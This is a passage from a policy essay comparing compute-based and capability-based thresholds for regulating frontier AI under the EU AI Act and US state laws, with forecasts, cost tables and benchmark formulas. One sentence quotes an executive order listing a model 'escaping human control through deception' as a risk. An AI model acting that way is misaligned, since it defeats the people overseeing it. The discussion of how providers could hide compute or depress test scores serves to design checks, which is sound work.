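Erben and colleagues mostly agree with the Commission. When a model combines two specialised models built from the same base, they count the base model's compute once and add the compute used for each specialisation. But for a mixture of experts assembled from existing models, they suggest counting only the constituent trained with the most compute, because such a combination draws on existing abilities and may not create new ones. Under that exception, a model assembled from ten separately trained models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 9 × 10^24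 FLOP, below the European threshold. Under the Commission's rule, it would count as 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recognise that developers could use the exception to hide compute, though they know of no evidence that anyone does.

Auxiliary models help to train the main model. A reward model, for example, learns to grade answers, and the developer then trains the main model to earn better grades. The Commission excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models. Erben and colleagues also exclude it if the auxiliary model is already trained and is only run during the main model's training. If two models train each other, as when one makes images and the other learns to spot fakes, Erben and colleagues count the compute used to train both.

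Fine-tuning can use very little compute. AllenAI, a research institute, fine-tuned a 405-billion-parameter model called Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers, and compared its responses with those of a frozen earlier copy. Erben and colleagues estimate that this step, including running the frozen copy, used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the original training. The model's average score on a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2. However useful such a step is, it uses too little compute to affect whether a model crosses a threshold under any counting rule.

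The Commission mostly leaves failed and discarded runs out of the total, reasoning that a failed experiment improves the final model only through what people learn from it. It also excludes tests and red-teaming because they measure a model's abilities without adding any. Safety training counts towards the total, and Erben and colleagues warn against exempting it because the same training often makes a model both safer and more capable.

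### One model on both sides of the threshold

An example shows how much these choices can matter. A developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens are private synthetic data, selected from three trillion generated by a larger in-house model with 400 billion active parameters. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates another trillion tokens of attempted solutions, and the developer trains it on all of them.

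| Step | Operations | Pre-training only (Heim and Koessler) | Erben and colleagues | Commission's annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing the attempted solutions | 2 × 10^23 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training on those attempts | 6 × 10^23 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generating the private synthetic data | 2.4 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **8.4 × 10^24** | **9.2 × 10^24** | **1.16 × 10^25** |

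Only the Commission's count puts the model above 10^25. Under the annex, the total would fall to 9.2 × 10^24 if the developer had made the synthetic data public, though the model would be the same. The difference between those two totals is within the 30% margin of error, but that margin is for honest uncertainty and wouldn't excuse a provider that knowingly left the data out.

The same question could arise in California at ten times the scale. The model's total would be 9.2 × 10^25 without the private data and 1.16 × 10^26 with it, and SB 53 doesn't make clear which figure is right. A developer might argue that generating data is not part of a training run, while the state might answer that the run could not have happened without the data.

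The total also matters to companies that modify the model, because under the European Commission's *General FAQ* they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

### Integers and number formats

Computers can store numbers with more or fewer bits, and chips calculate faster with fewer. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles an H100's peak speed. Both the Commission and Erben et al. count every operation as one, whatever the format, so developers who switch to shorter formats can reach a threshold in fewer chip-hours. A model trained in 32-bit arithmetic is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, so there is little reason to give the longer format more weight.

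Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 counts integer operations toward its threshold. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, so a developer that replaced most of its floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic could, on a literal reading, stay under the Act's threshold with any amount of computation, though the Commission could still designate the model.

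Researchers have already tried designs that partly do this. BitNet, an experimental type of language model, uses one-bit parameters, which lets it replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the parameter formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. A BitNet the size of Llama 3.1 405B, trained on the same amount of data, would then have a total of only 10^24 operations.

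That adjustment looks wrong to me. It is based on how much less *energy* the simpler operations use, but a FLOP threshold is a number of operations, and the paper's own rule gives each operation the same weight regardless of format. Removing every multiplication would roughly halve the count. If its additions were in floating-point arithmetic, the Llama-sized model would still come to about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold.

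### Checking a declared figure

A provider that wants to avoid extra duties has a reason to underreport its compute. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy use. Regulators can demand these documents, but most of the numbers still come from the provider.

The easiest check is to compare the two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Smaller gaps are weak evidence, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A regulator could add a third estimate by calculating chip-hours from the electricity used.

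A dishonest provider can make both methods of counting compute give the same false total. Suppose a training run used 1.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. If the provider understates the number of tokens by a quarter and reports 30% utilisation, both methods give 9 × 10^24. The chip-hours and the electricity bill are still genuine, and 30% is a normal utilisation.

Comparing the results of the hardware and parameter methods can be circular. Developers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens their chips process per second, using the parameter method's figure of six operations per parameter. If a provider puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the two results have to match, so their agreement is not evidence that the token count is correct. For an independent check, a regulator would need utilisation logs from the hardware itself or reliable evidence of how much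 data the model processed.

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected, because they need this information for billing and maintenance. These records therefore come from someone other than the developer. A customer that runs tens of thousands of chips together for weeks on a fast network is probably doing a large training run.

These records give an upper limit, which may be far above the actual total. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. If a cloud company's records showed that many chips in use for 100 days, the chips could have performed at most 1.4 × 10^26 operations at peak speed, enough to pass the American threshold. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, the total would be 8.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. At 40%, a run of Llama's size would need only about 68 of the 100 days, and the records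 might not show what the chips did on the other days.

A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies or use its own data centres. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies at all. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm the figures.

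A regulator can also test the finished model to check whether it performs too well for its declared compute. Its scores across many tests allow a rough estimate of the compute used to train it. The regulator needs no trade secrets for this and could use it for spot checks on models declared to be well below a threshold.

Good engineering and under-reporting can both make a model look unusually capable for its declared compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68%, with about 2% more compute. DeepSeek-V3 would probably have looked suspicious too. According to DeepSeek, it outperformed other open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, although its training took less than a tenth of Llama's compute. Yet its published chip-hours are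 consistent with the declared figure. An unusually strong result is a good reason to ask for more documents, but it can't show that a provider lied.

None of these checks would reliably catch a provider that falsifies its records consistently. An employee who knows how many tokens the model really processed could expose the falsification, so Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers. EU law already protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act. Researchers have also proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors to read, but the necessary technology doesn't exist yet, and it would work only if governments, chipmakers and cloud companies around the world adopted it.

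## Setting the number and revising it

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because training runs keep growing. Epoch AI knew of four models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and 24 a year later. A legislature that picks a number therefore also has to decide whether the number should change, who may change it, and in which direction.

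### How many models each number covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecast in April 2025 how many publicly released models would exceed each threshold. The table gives the median forecast for the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
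| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would remove about two-thirds of the models covered at the end of 2026, but only half of those covered two years later. By then 81 models would be above 10^26, slightly more than the 77 above 10^25 at the end of 2026. A tenfold increase would therefore offset about two years of growth in the number of models covered.

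In the median forecast, the number of new models above 10^25 also rises each year, from 32 in 2026 to 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, though the percentage growth slows.

These totals differ from the number of models the EU would supervise. They are cumulative, so they include old models that may no longer be offered, and they also include models available only in China. But they leave out companies that modify someone else's model, some of which may have duties of their own. The forecast also draws on a database of "notable" models (well known, widely used, expensive or technically advanced ones), so it misses some others. The database misses few models near the frontier, but the medians are still more likely to be too low than too high.

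### What the forecast assumes

Kumar and Manning started from the total amount of computation available for AI and then estimated how developers would divide it among models.

They assumed that the total would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth they found in Epoch's data for 2017 to 2023 and the 3.4-fold growth in a more detailed projection. They gave the projection three times as much weight and acknowledge that this weighting is subjective.

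They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments, running models for users, and other work. Estimates of this split vary widely. In one of Epoch's own models, the training share is 90% in 2024 and falls to 70% by 2028.

The next assumption is that the largest model of each year uses between 5% and 50% of that year's total training compute. GPT-3 used 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022. At 50%, at most two developers could train a model of that size, and at 5% up to twenty could, so a low share results in many more large models. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to compete at the frontier, so they made low shares more likely in their forecast.

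To divide up the remaining compute, Kumar and Manning used a pattern that held every year from 2017 to 2023, in which models in one size range together received roughly ten times as much compute as models a tenth of their size. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models within a factor of ten of it received about 90% of all training compute. The forecasting program draws random models from each size range until it uses up that range's share, then counts how many exceed the threshold. They ran the program 1,000 times to get the intervals.

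In a test on 2020 to 2023, the method's intervals contained every historical count. The model had been fitted to data from the same years, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be.

A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), instead starts from investment in the largest training run. Its central estimate is about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030, the central estimate is 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The central estimate for 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is little evidence that the database is complete.

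Projections of this kind can also leave a very wide range. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 for three dates up to August 2026. Across the three dates, their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007.

### Models, developers and estimates

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, names 33 models that Epoch thinks reached 10^25 FLOP. They come from 12 developers, and 19 are from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Epoch names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. The total of 33 had already reached the lower end of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025.

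Almost all of the compute figures are estimates. Only one, for Inflection-2, comes directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch rates nine of the 33 models as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. The high-precision ratings are mostly for models whose developers disclosed the number of parameters and the amount of data. For eight of the speculative ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no figure, but infers from the models' quality and their developers' supply of chips that they are above the threshold.

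Epoch estimated the training compute of several models from their test scores because their developers had disclosed too little. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed it above the European threshold of 10^25. Six of the 33 listed models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small overestimate could have put them on the list by mistake.

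The count also depends on what Epoch treats as a separate model. Epoch leaves out the many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B but lists o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, even though OpenAI may have built all three on the same base. In its forecast, Epoch is stricter and counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted every version on the market would get a higher total than Epoch gets with either method.

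This helps in judging the conflicting totals that circulated in 2026. In April, the technology website Tech Jacks Solutions reported that 12 notable models in Epoch's database had crossed 10^25. In May, its *Epoch AI May 2026* reported that the total had risen to more than 30 in 12 days.

Developers can't have released some twenty such models in 12 days, so the two reports must have counted different things. The April report's count of twelve matches the number of developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, so it may have counted developers instead of models, or it may have included only models with reliable estimates. Epoch's *Data on AI Models* had already reported more than 30 models as of June 2025, after a year in which developers announced about two a month, so "more than 30" was a year out of date by May 2026.

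If developers had kept announcing two such models a month after June 2025, the total would be about 70 in December 2026. This extrapolation falls within Kumar and Manning's range of 51 to 119.

Even a complete list would leave many individual cases unresolved. Epoch AI, whose database contained more than 3,600 models in October 2026, labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right to within a factor of three, "likely" if within a factor of ten, and "speculative" if within a factor of thirty. For a "likely" estimate of 2 × 10^25, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 2 × 10^24, well below the European threshold, to 2 × 10^26, above the American one.

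### GPT-5 and the missing giants

In both forecasts, the largest training runs keep growing. However, Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the company's previous large model, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows the long first stage.

This refers only to the final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall, including experiments, because its projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Most experiments don't count toward thresholds, so a developer that uses more compute to find a good method and less on the final run can declare a lower total and have a better model.

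Epoch's mid-2025 list gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. If that is roughly right, GPT-5 was below 10^26 FLOP, so OpenAI's flagship would not have been a "frontier model" under California's definition. It could still have been above the European threshold.

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies were using.

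One flagship model does not overturn the trend in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. However, growth at that rate from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, would have led to a training run of several times 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. Either nobody has done a run that large or nobody has disclosed one, and a count based on public information can't show which.

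### Chip-hours and dollars

Legislators often think of a compute threshold as a limit on who can afford to cross it. Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* converted both numbers into monetary costs in 2024. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has to comply with such rules.

He assumed that a developer would rent Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour, use 8-bit arithmetic and achieve 40% of the chips' peak speed. At that rate, one chip performs about 2.9 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million. He added 50% for bugs, cluster failures and mistakes, which brought the cost to about $10 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26.

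Rental prices differ from contract to contract, and not every developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic. At the same 40% utilisation, but without Clark's allowance for failures, a plausible range of $2 to $3 an hour gives these costs:

| Threshold and number format | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, 8-bit | 3.5 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| 10^25, 16-bit | 7 million | $14 million | $21 million |
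| 10^26, 8-bit | 35 million | $69 million | $104 million |
| 10^26, 16-bit | 70 million | $140 million | $211 million |

According to Epoch AI, the AI chip performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. If rents had fallen to match, Clark's $104 million would have shrunk to about $35 million by December 2026, and his $10 million to about $3.5 million. These figures are rough, because Epoch measures spending on chips, not rents, and most of the improvement came in a jump when companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

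The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If a single training run could use all of it at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would pass 10^25 floating-point operations in under five hours and 10^26 in about two days. In 2023, only a handful of companies carried out runs of 10^25 operations.

Based on his figures, Clark expected the EU to end up regulating far more companies and systems than it had anticipated, because many companies had spent more than $10 million on a single training run but very few had spent $100 million. He guessed that the French company Mistral was already covered because of its Mistral Large model.

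Epoch later used Mistral Large's reported cost to estimate the model at 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The prediction also looks right for systems, since the known total rose from four to 33 in about a year and a half. It is harder to judge for companies, because twelve developers is not an enormous number and some of them, such as the Saudi oil company Aramco, may not offer their models in Europe.

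### Why revision pulls both ways

Before revising the threshold, a regulator has to decide what the original number was for. Suppose the drafters chose 10^25 in 2023 because models trained with that much compute had worrying abilities. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, the same abilities take a sixteenth as much compute after three years. The threshold should fall to about 6 × 10^23 to keep covering models that have them.

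If they instead chose it because it picked out the handful of models at the frontier, the threshold should rise with frontier training compute. That compute grows about fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years, which would put the threshold at about 1.25 × 10^27. The two answers differ by a factor of 2,000, even though each is consistent with a possible reason for the original number.

Erben and colleagues prefer the second purpose, identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of ability gets harder as algorithms improve. Measuring the improvement is expensive because researchers would have to train large models with and without a new technique and compare them. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could pay for such experiments.

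Erben and colleagues also worry about how many models a lower threshold would cover. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, and fewer than half of them were notable. Lowering the European threshold towards that level would subject hundreds of models to the duties meant for the most advanced ones. A regulator could exempt models developed before a certain date, but this would complicate the rule. They therefore treat lowering the threshold as a last resort and would rather deal with small but capable models by other means, such as the Commission's power to designate them individually.

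Regulators' limited capacity is another reason to raise the threshold. Each assessment requires technical experts and time, so a regulator that can examine 15 models properly gains little from a rule that covers 77.

Society may also adapt to a capability. Once people have defences against it, for example because companies have repaired the software flaws that models can find, regulators can raise a threshold without exposing anyone to more risk. This argument is hard to apply, though, because regulators can count models and staff but have no comparable measure of how well society has adapted.

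A revised threshold would still miss some improvements. Zach Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which six openly available models read and built on one another's answers. Together they outscored GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answer quality. Harned points out that each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but so was GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 by Epoch's estimate. A threshold is still hard to apply to the combination, because nobody trained it as a single model and it has no single compute total to compare with the threshold.

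### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A law could define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, rather than set a fixed number and revise it. In an example from Kumar and Manning, a regulator notes the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. The rule then covers any model trained during those three months with at least a tenth of the earlier model's compute.

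Under such a rule, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. If the law covered only models within a factor of about three of the largest, the median would be 6 to 8 a year. A factor of about thirty would raise it to 20 to 24.

The count stays steady because it depends on ratios. When total compute grows fourfold, the largest run and the threshold also grow roughly fourfold, so about the same number of models falls between them. But Kumar and Manning assume that the ratios follow the same pattern each year, and much of the forecast's steadiness comes from that assumption. The historical count varied more. There were 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

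The figures for relative and fixed thresholds are not directly comparable, because the relative figures include only new models while the fixed ones are cumulative. If models stayed covered permanently, a relative threshold that added 15 a year would cover 60 after four years. The total would stay steady only if older models dropped out as the frontier advanced.

Suppose a law reclassified models continuously in this way. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would be exempt. If a company then announced a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and every model on Epoch's mid-2025 list that has a numerical estimate would become exempt without having become any safer.

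A threshold that rises with the frontier would give developers reasons to disclose or conceal their largest training runs strategically, as Erben and colleagues warn. A company planning a new model also couldn't be sure in advance whether the law would cover it. Because such a threshold doesn't account for better algorithms, it suits a regulator that wants to study the most advanced models but not one that wants to control a particular ability.

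One remedy they suggest is to tie the threshold to the general growth trend rather than to a single run. A threshold that started at 10^25 in August 2025, when the European duties began to apply, and rose fivefold a year would have reached about 8.5 × 10^25 by December 2026. Developers could look up next year's figure, but somebody would have to correct the schedule if growth slowed.

A law could also cover a fixed number of models by rank, such as the ten largest, but someone would still have to choose the number. In September 2025, Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. By October 2026, it had cut this to the five largest.

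### The case for 10^26 and the case for 10^25

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because they think the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The AI Act's wording gives them some support. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model that was among the best in 2023 may no longer meet the definition.

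Under the proposal, the enforcing authority would then review the number twice a year with outside experts. Each review would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become. Since training compute roughly doubles every six months, the authority would have to set each threshold with the next doubling in mind. It should also publish the range it expects for later thresholds, because a large training run takes two to six months and a developer could otherwise be surprised by a rule change halfway through.

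The study's summary recommends the twice-yearly reviews, but a later chapter leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react faster to a breakthrough. The two approaches could be combined, with regular reviews and an emergency procedure between them.

Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold of 10^26 would cover about 24 models at the end of 2026, not far above the study's target of 10 to 20, and 47 a year later. The recommendation therefore makes sense only with the reviews.

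The study also accepts that 10^25 "may be reasonable" if the EU wants to cover a broader range of models with a possible systemic impact. Epoch's evidence makes a stronger case for 10^25 than that wording suggests. Of the 25 models on the mid-2025 list with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is below it, and GPT-5 probably is too, so with a threshold of 10^26 the presumption of systemic risk might not have covered OpenAI's flagship model.

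The legal consequences of setting the threshold wrongly also favour 10^25 over 10^26. With a threshold of 10^26, the Commission would have to make the case for designating any model between the two figures, whereas with the lower threshold the model's provider has to rebut the presumption. Shifting that burden to the Commission makes little sense if the reason for raising the threshold is that the regulator is short of staff.

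The burden on the regulator may also be smaller than one would expect from the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, and a company that has set up security and incident reporting for one model can presumably reuse much of that work for the next, though each model still has to be evaluated separately.

The most important figure in this dispute is therefore the number of evaluations the EU's AI Office can carry out, which Erben and colleagues list among the questions they could not answer. If the office can carry out around 20 a year, their recommendation is hard to avoid. If it can rely mostly on providers' own evaluations and examine a few models closely, the 10^25 threshold remains workable for some time, and a separate exemption for plainly outdated models would remove most of those covered unnecessarily.

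### Who can change the number

The AI Act's Article 51(3), which Harned quotes, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act (a legal measure that changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure) when this is necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art". It gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples. The Commission could justify a change in either direction, because algorithmic improvements suggest a lower number, while more efficient hardware, which lets more developers reach any given amount of training compute, suggests a higher one.

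The procedure would make frequent changes awkward. Under Article 97, a delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. If the Commission revised the number twice a year, scrutiny of each revision could take six months, as long as the revision would then be in force.

The Commission had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, when the amendments to the Act came into force. Legislators could have raised it in those amendments but left it unchanged.

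In the United States, the Secretary of Commerce's power to update the federal thresholds ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, including its definition of a frontier model, and recommend changes. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can't change the threshold itself, so 10^26 stays in force until the legislature amends the law.

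New York and Illinois also wrote 10^26 into their statutes, where their legislatures can amend it. New York's legislature can revise a definition quickly, as it did when it dropped the RAISE Act's cost condition before the Act took effect. If California changed its number and the other two states did not, the three would lose the common definition that makes their laws easy to comply with together.

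American export controls on computers have had this problem for much longer. The government had to revise their performance limits repeatedly as ordinary computers reached them.

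## Thresholds based on what a model can do

A compute threshold goes out of date because developers keep getting more ability out of the same number of operations. A capability threshold avoids this by covering models based on what tests show they can do. The same duties would then apply to a small, efficient model and a large, wasteful one if both had the same dangerous ability. But the same model can pass or fail depending on how evaluators run the test.

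### From an ability to a pass mark

Suppose a legislature wants to cover models that could help criminals break into computers. It, or a regulator acting for it, would have to:

1. Name the ability precisely. "Hacking" could mean anything from guessing passwords to finding flaws that nobody knew about.
2. Choose a test, such as a set of browser flaws that the model must turn into working attacks.
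3. Fix the conditions, including which tools the model gets, how long it may work, how many attempts count and whether its safeguards are switched off.
4. Set the pass mark, for example success on half of the flaws.
5. Decide who runs the test.
6. Say what follows from an unclear result, for instance if the model succeeds on 48% of the flaws with a margin of error of five points.

American drafters have mostly stopped after the first step. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper written soon after the veto of California's SB 1047, describes two attempts. One was in Executive Order 14110, which had a compute threshold and also a broad definition covering large models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,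 automating the discovery of software flaws for cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so the order settled part of the third step. But the definition named no test or pass mark, and the order's reporting duty relied on the compute threshold instead.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 had a different kind of capability test. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024 on common benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Because the reference year was fixed, the bill would have covered smaller training runs as algorithms improved. The drafters later replaced this test with the $100 million cost condition, which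 narrowed the bill's coverage instead of widening it. The original test would have been awkward to apply, because developers would have had to compare their models with a 10^26 model from 2024, and no model known that year had used that much compute.

### "Match or exceed"

The European Union went further by putting a capability test at the centre of its AI Act. The Act uses compute only to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

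The definition doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced. Suppose the three best models score 90, 88 and 80 on a test, and a new one scores 84. The new model scores below the top two but above the third, so whether it meets the definition may depend on whether two or three models count. A model might also match the leaders at mathematics but lag behind them at programming, and the definition doesn't specify whether that is enough. It also doesn't specify whether a provider should compare its model with the leaders at the time of release or with today's. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act adds that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market, so a model could turn out to meet the definition months after its release without having changed.

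In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre released six outside studies to inform how the EU applies these rules. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), suggests a numerical test for "match or exceed". A regulator would run each model on a set of benchmarks, combine the results into one score, and compare it with a reference model's score. None of the six studies represents the Commission's position.

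The basket has six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options each, GPQA-diamond has questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 has the hardest problems in a mathematics set, and HumanEval has programming tasks. SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench test whether a model can carry out longer software and machine-learning jobs with tools. For their worked example, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the first four benchmarks on 33 models and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. This combination accounted for 69% of the variation. To score a model, a regulator would write each of the four results as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiply it by its weight, add up the products and subtract 5.25. The table applies this formula to OpenAI's GPT-4o,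 which Hobbhahn and colleagues chose arbitrarily as the reference model.

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The last column adds up to 6.23. Subtracting 5.25 gives a score of 0.98 (0.99 with unrounded weights), which becomes the threshold. Comparing some well-known models' scores with estimates of their training compute shows how differently the two kinds of threshold would treat them.

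| Model | Capability score | At or above GPT-4o's score? | Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | Yes | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | Yes | 7.9 × 10^24 | No |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | Yes | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | No | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

If the EU adopted this test with GPT-4o as the reference, the two Chinese models would count as having high-impact capabilities, even though the compute presumption does not cover them. Meta could use the same test to argue that Llama should be exempt.

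Which models meet the threshold depends on the reference model, though. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two score at least as high as OpenAI's o1-preview. The study considered o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o by July 2025. The method measures models consistently, but it leaves the choice of reference to the enforcing authority, which would have to decide which models are "most advanced" in the legal sense and place the threshold between the weakest of these and the strongest of the rest.

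To save money, providers would run the cheap benchmarks first. In the illustrative version, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro drops out. The next cut-offs are 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Llama 3.1 405B failed the first of these with 35.9% and narrowly passed the second with 45.2%. The study's summary suggests that one poor result is enough to drop out, but the detailed steps could mean that a model must fail both, so a regulation would have to specify which rule applies.

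The worked example also shows how a test can go wrong. DeepSeek-V3 came fifth of 33, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from it, came 31st because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out and call the exercise a proof of concept. Because a provider that wanted a low score could produce the same failure on purpose by setting a tight token limit, they recommend that regulators prescribe the prompts, the randomness setting, the number of runs and, for the longer jobs, the tools.

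They found that the ranking of models changed little when they removed a benchmark or added random errors to the results. This supports the overall order more than the placement of models near the threshold. Mistral Large, for example, scored 0.94, and an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it above GPT-4o.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguish between the best models. The study applies this label when the top three models score within a percentage point of the maximum, and says HumanEval may have reached that point by May 2025. It therefore recommends updating the benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months. A capability threshold would then need at least as much maintenance as a compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend that, for thresholds in general, policymakers should be able to replace the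 metric as well as the number.

### A year behind the best

Some definitions use a time lag to make the comparison with leading models more precise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, uses this definition to decide who can join, and made it deliberately broad so that more companies could contribute. A legislature that adopted the definition would be imposing duties based on a rule written to decide membership.

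In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar definition to decide which companies outside auditors should examine. It covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad range of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The main difference, according to the paper, is that it includes systems as well as models. An ordinary model could therefore become part of a frontier system if its developer added tools that made it much more capable.

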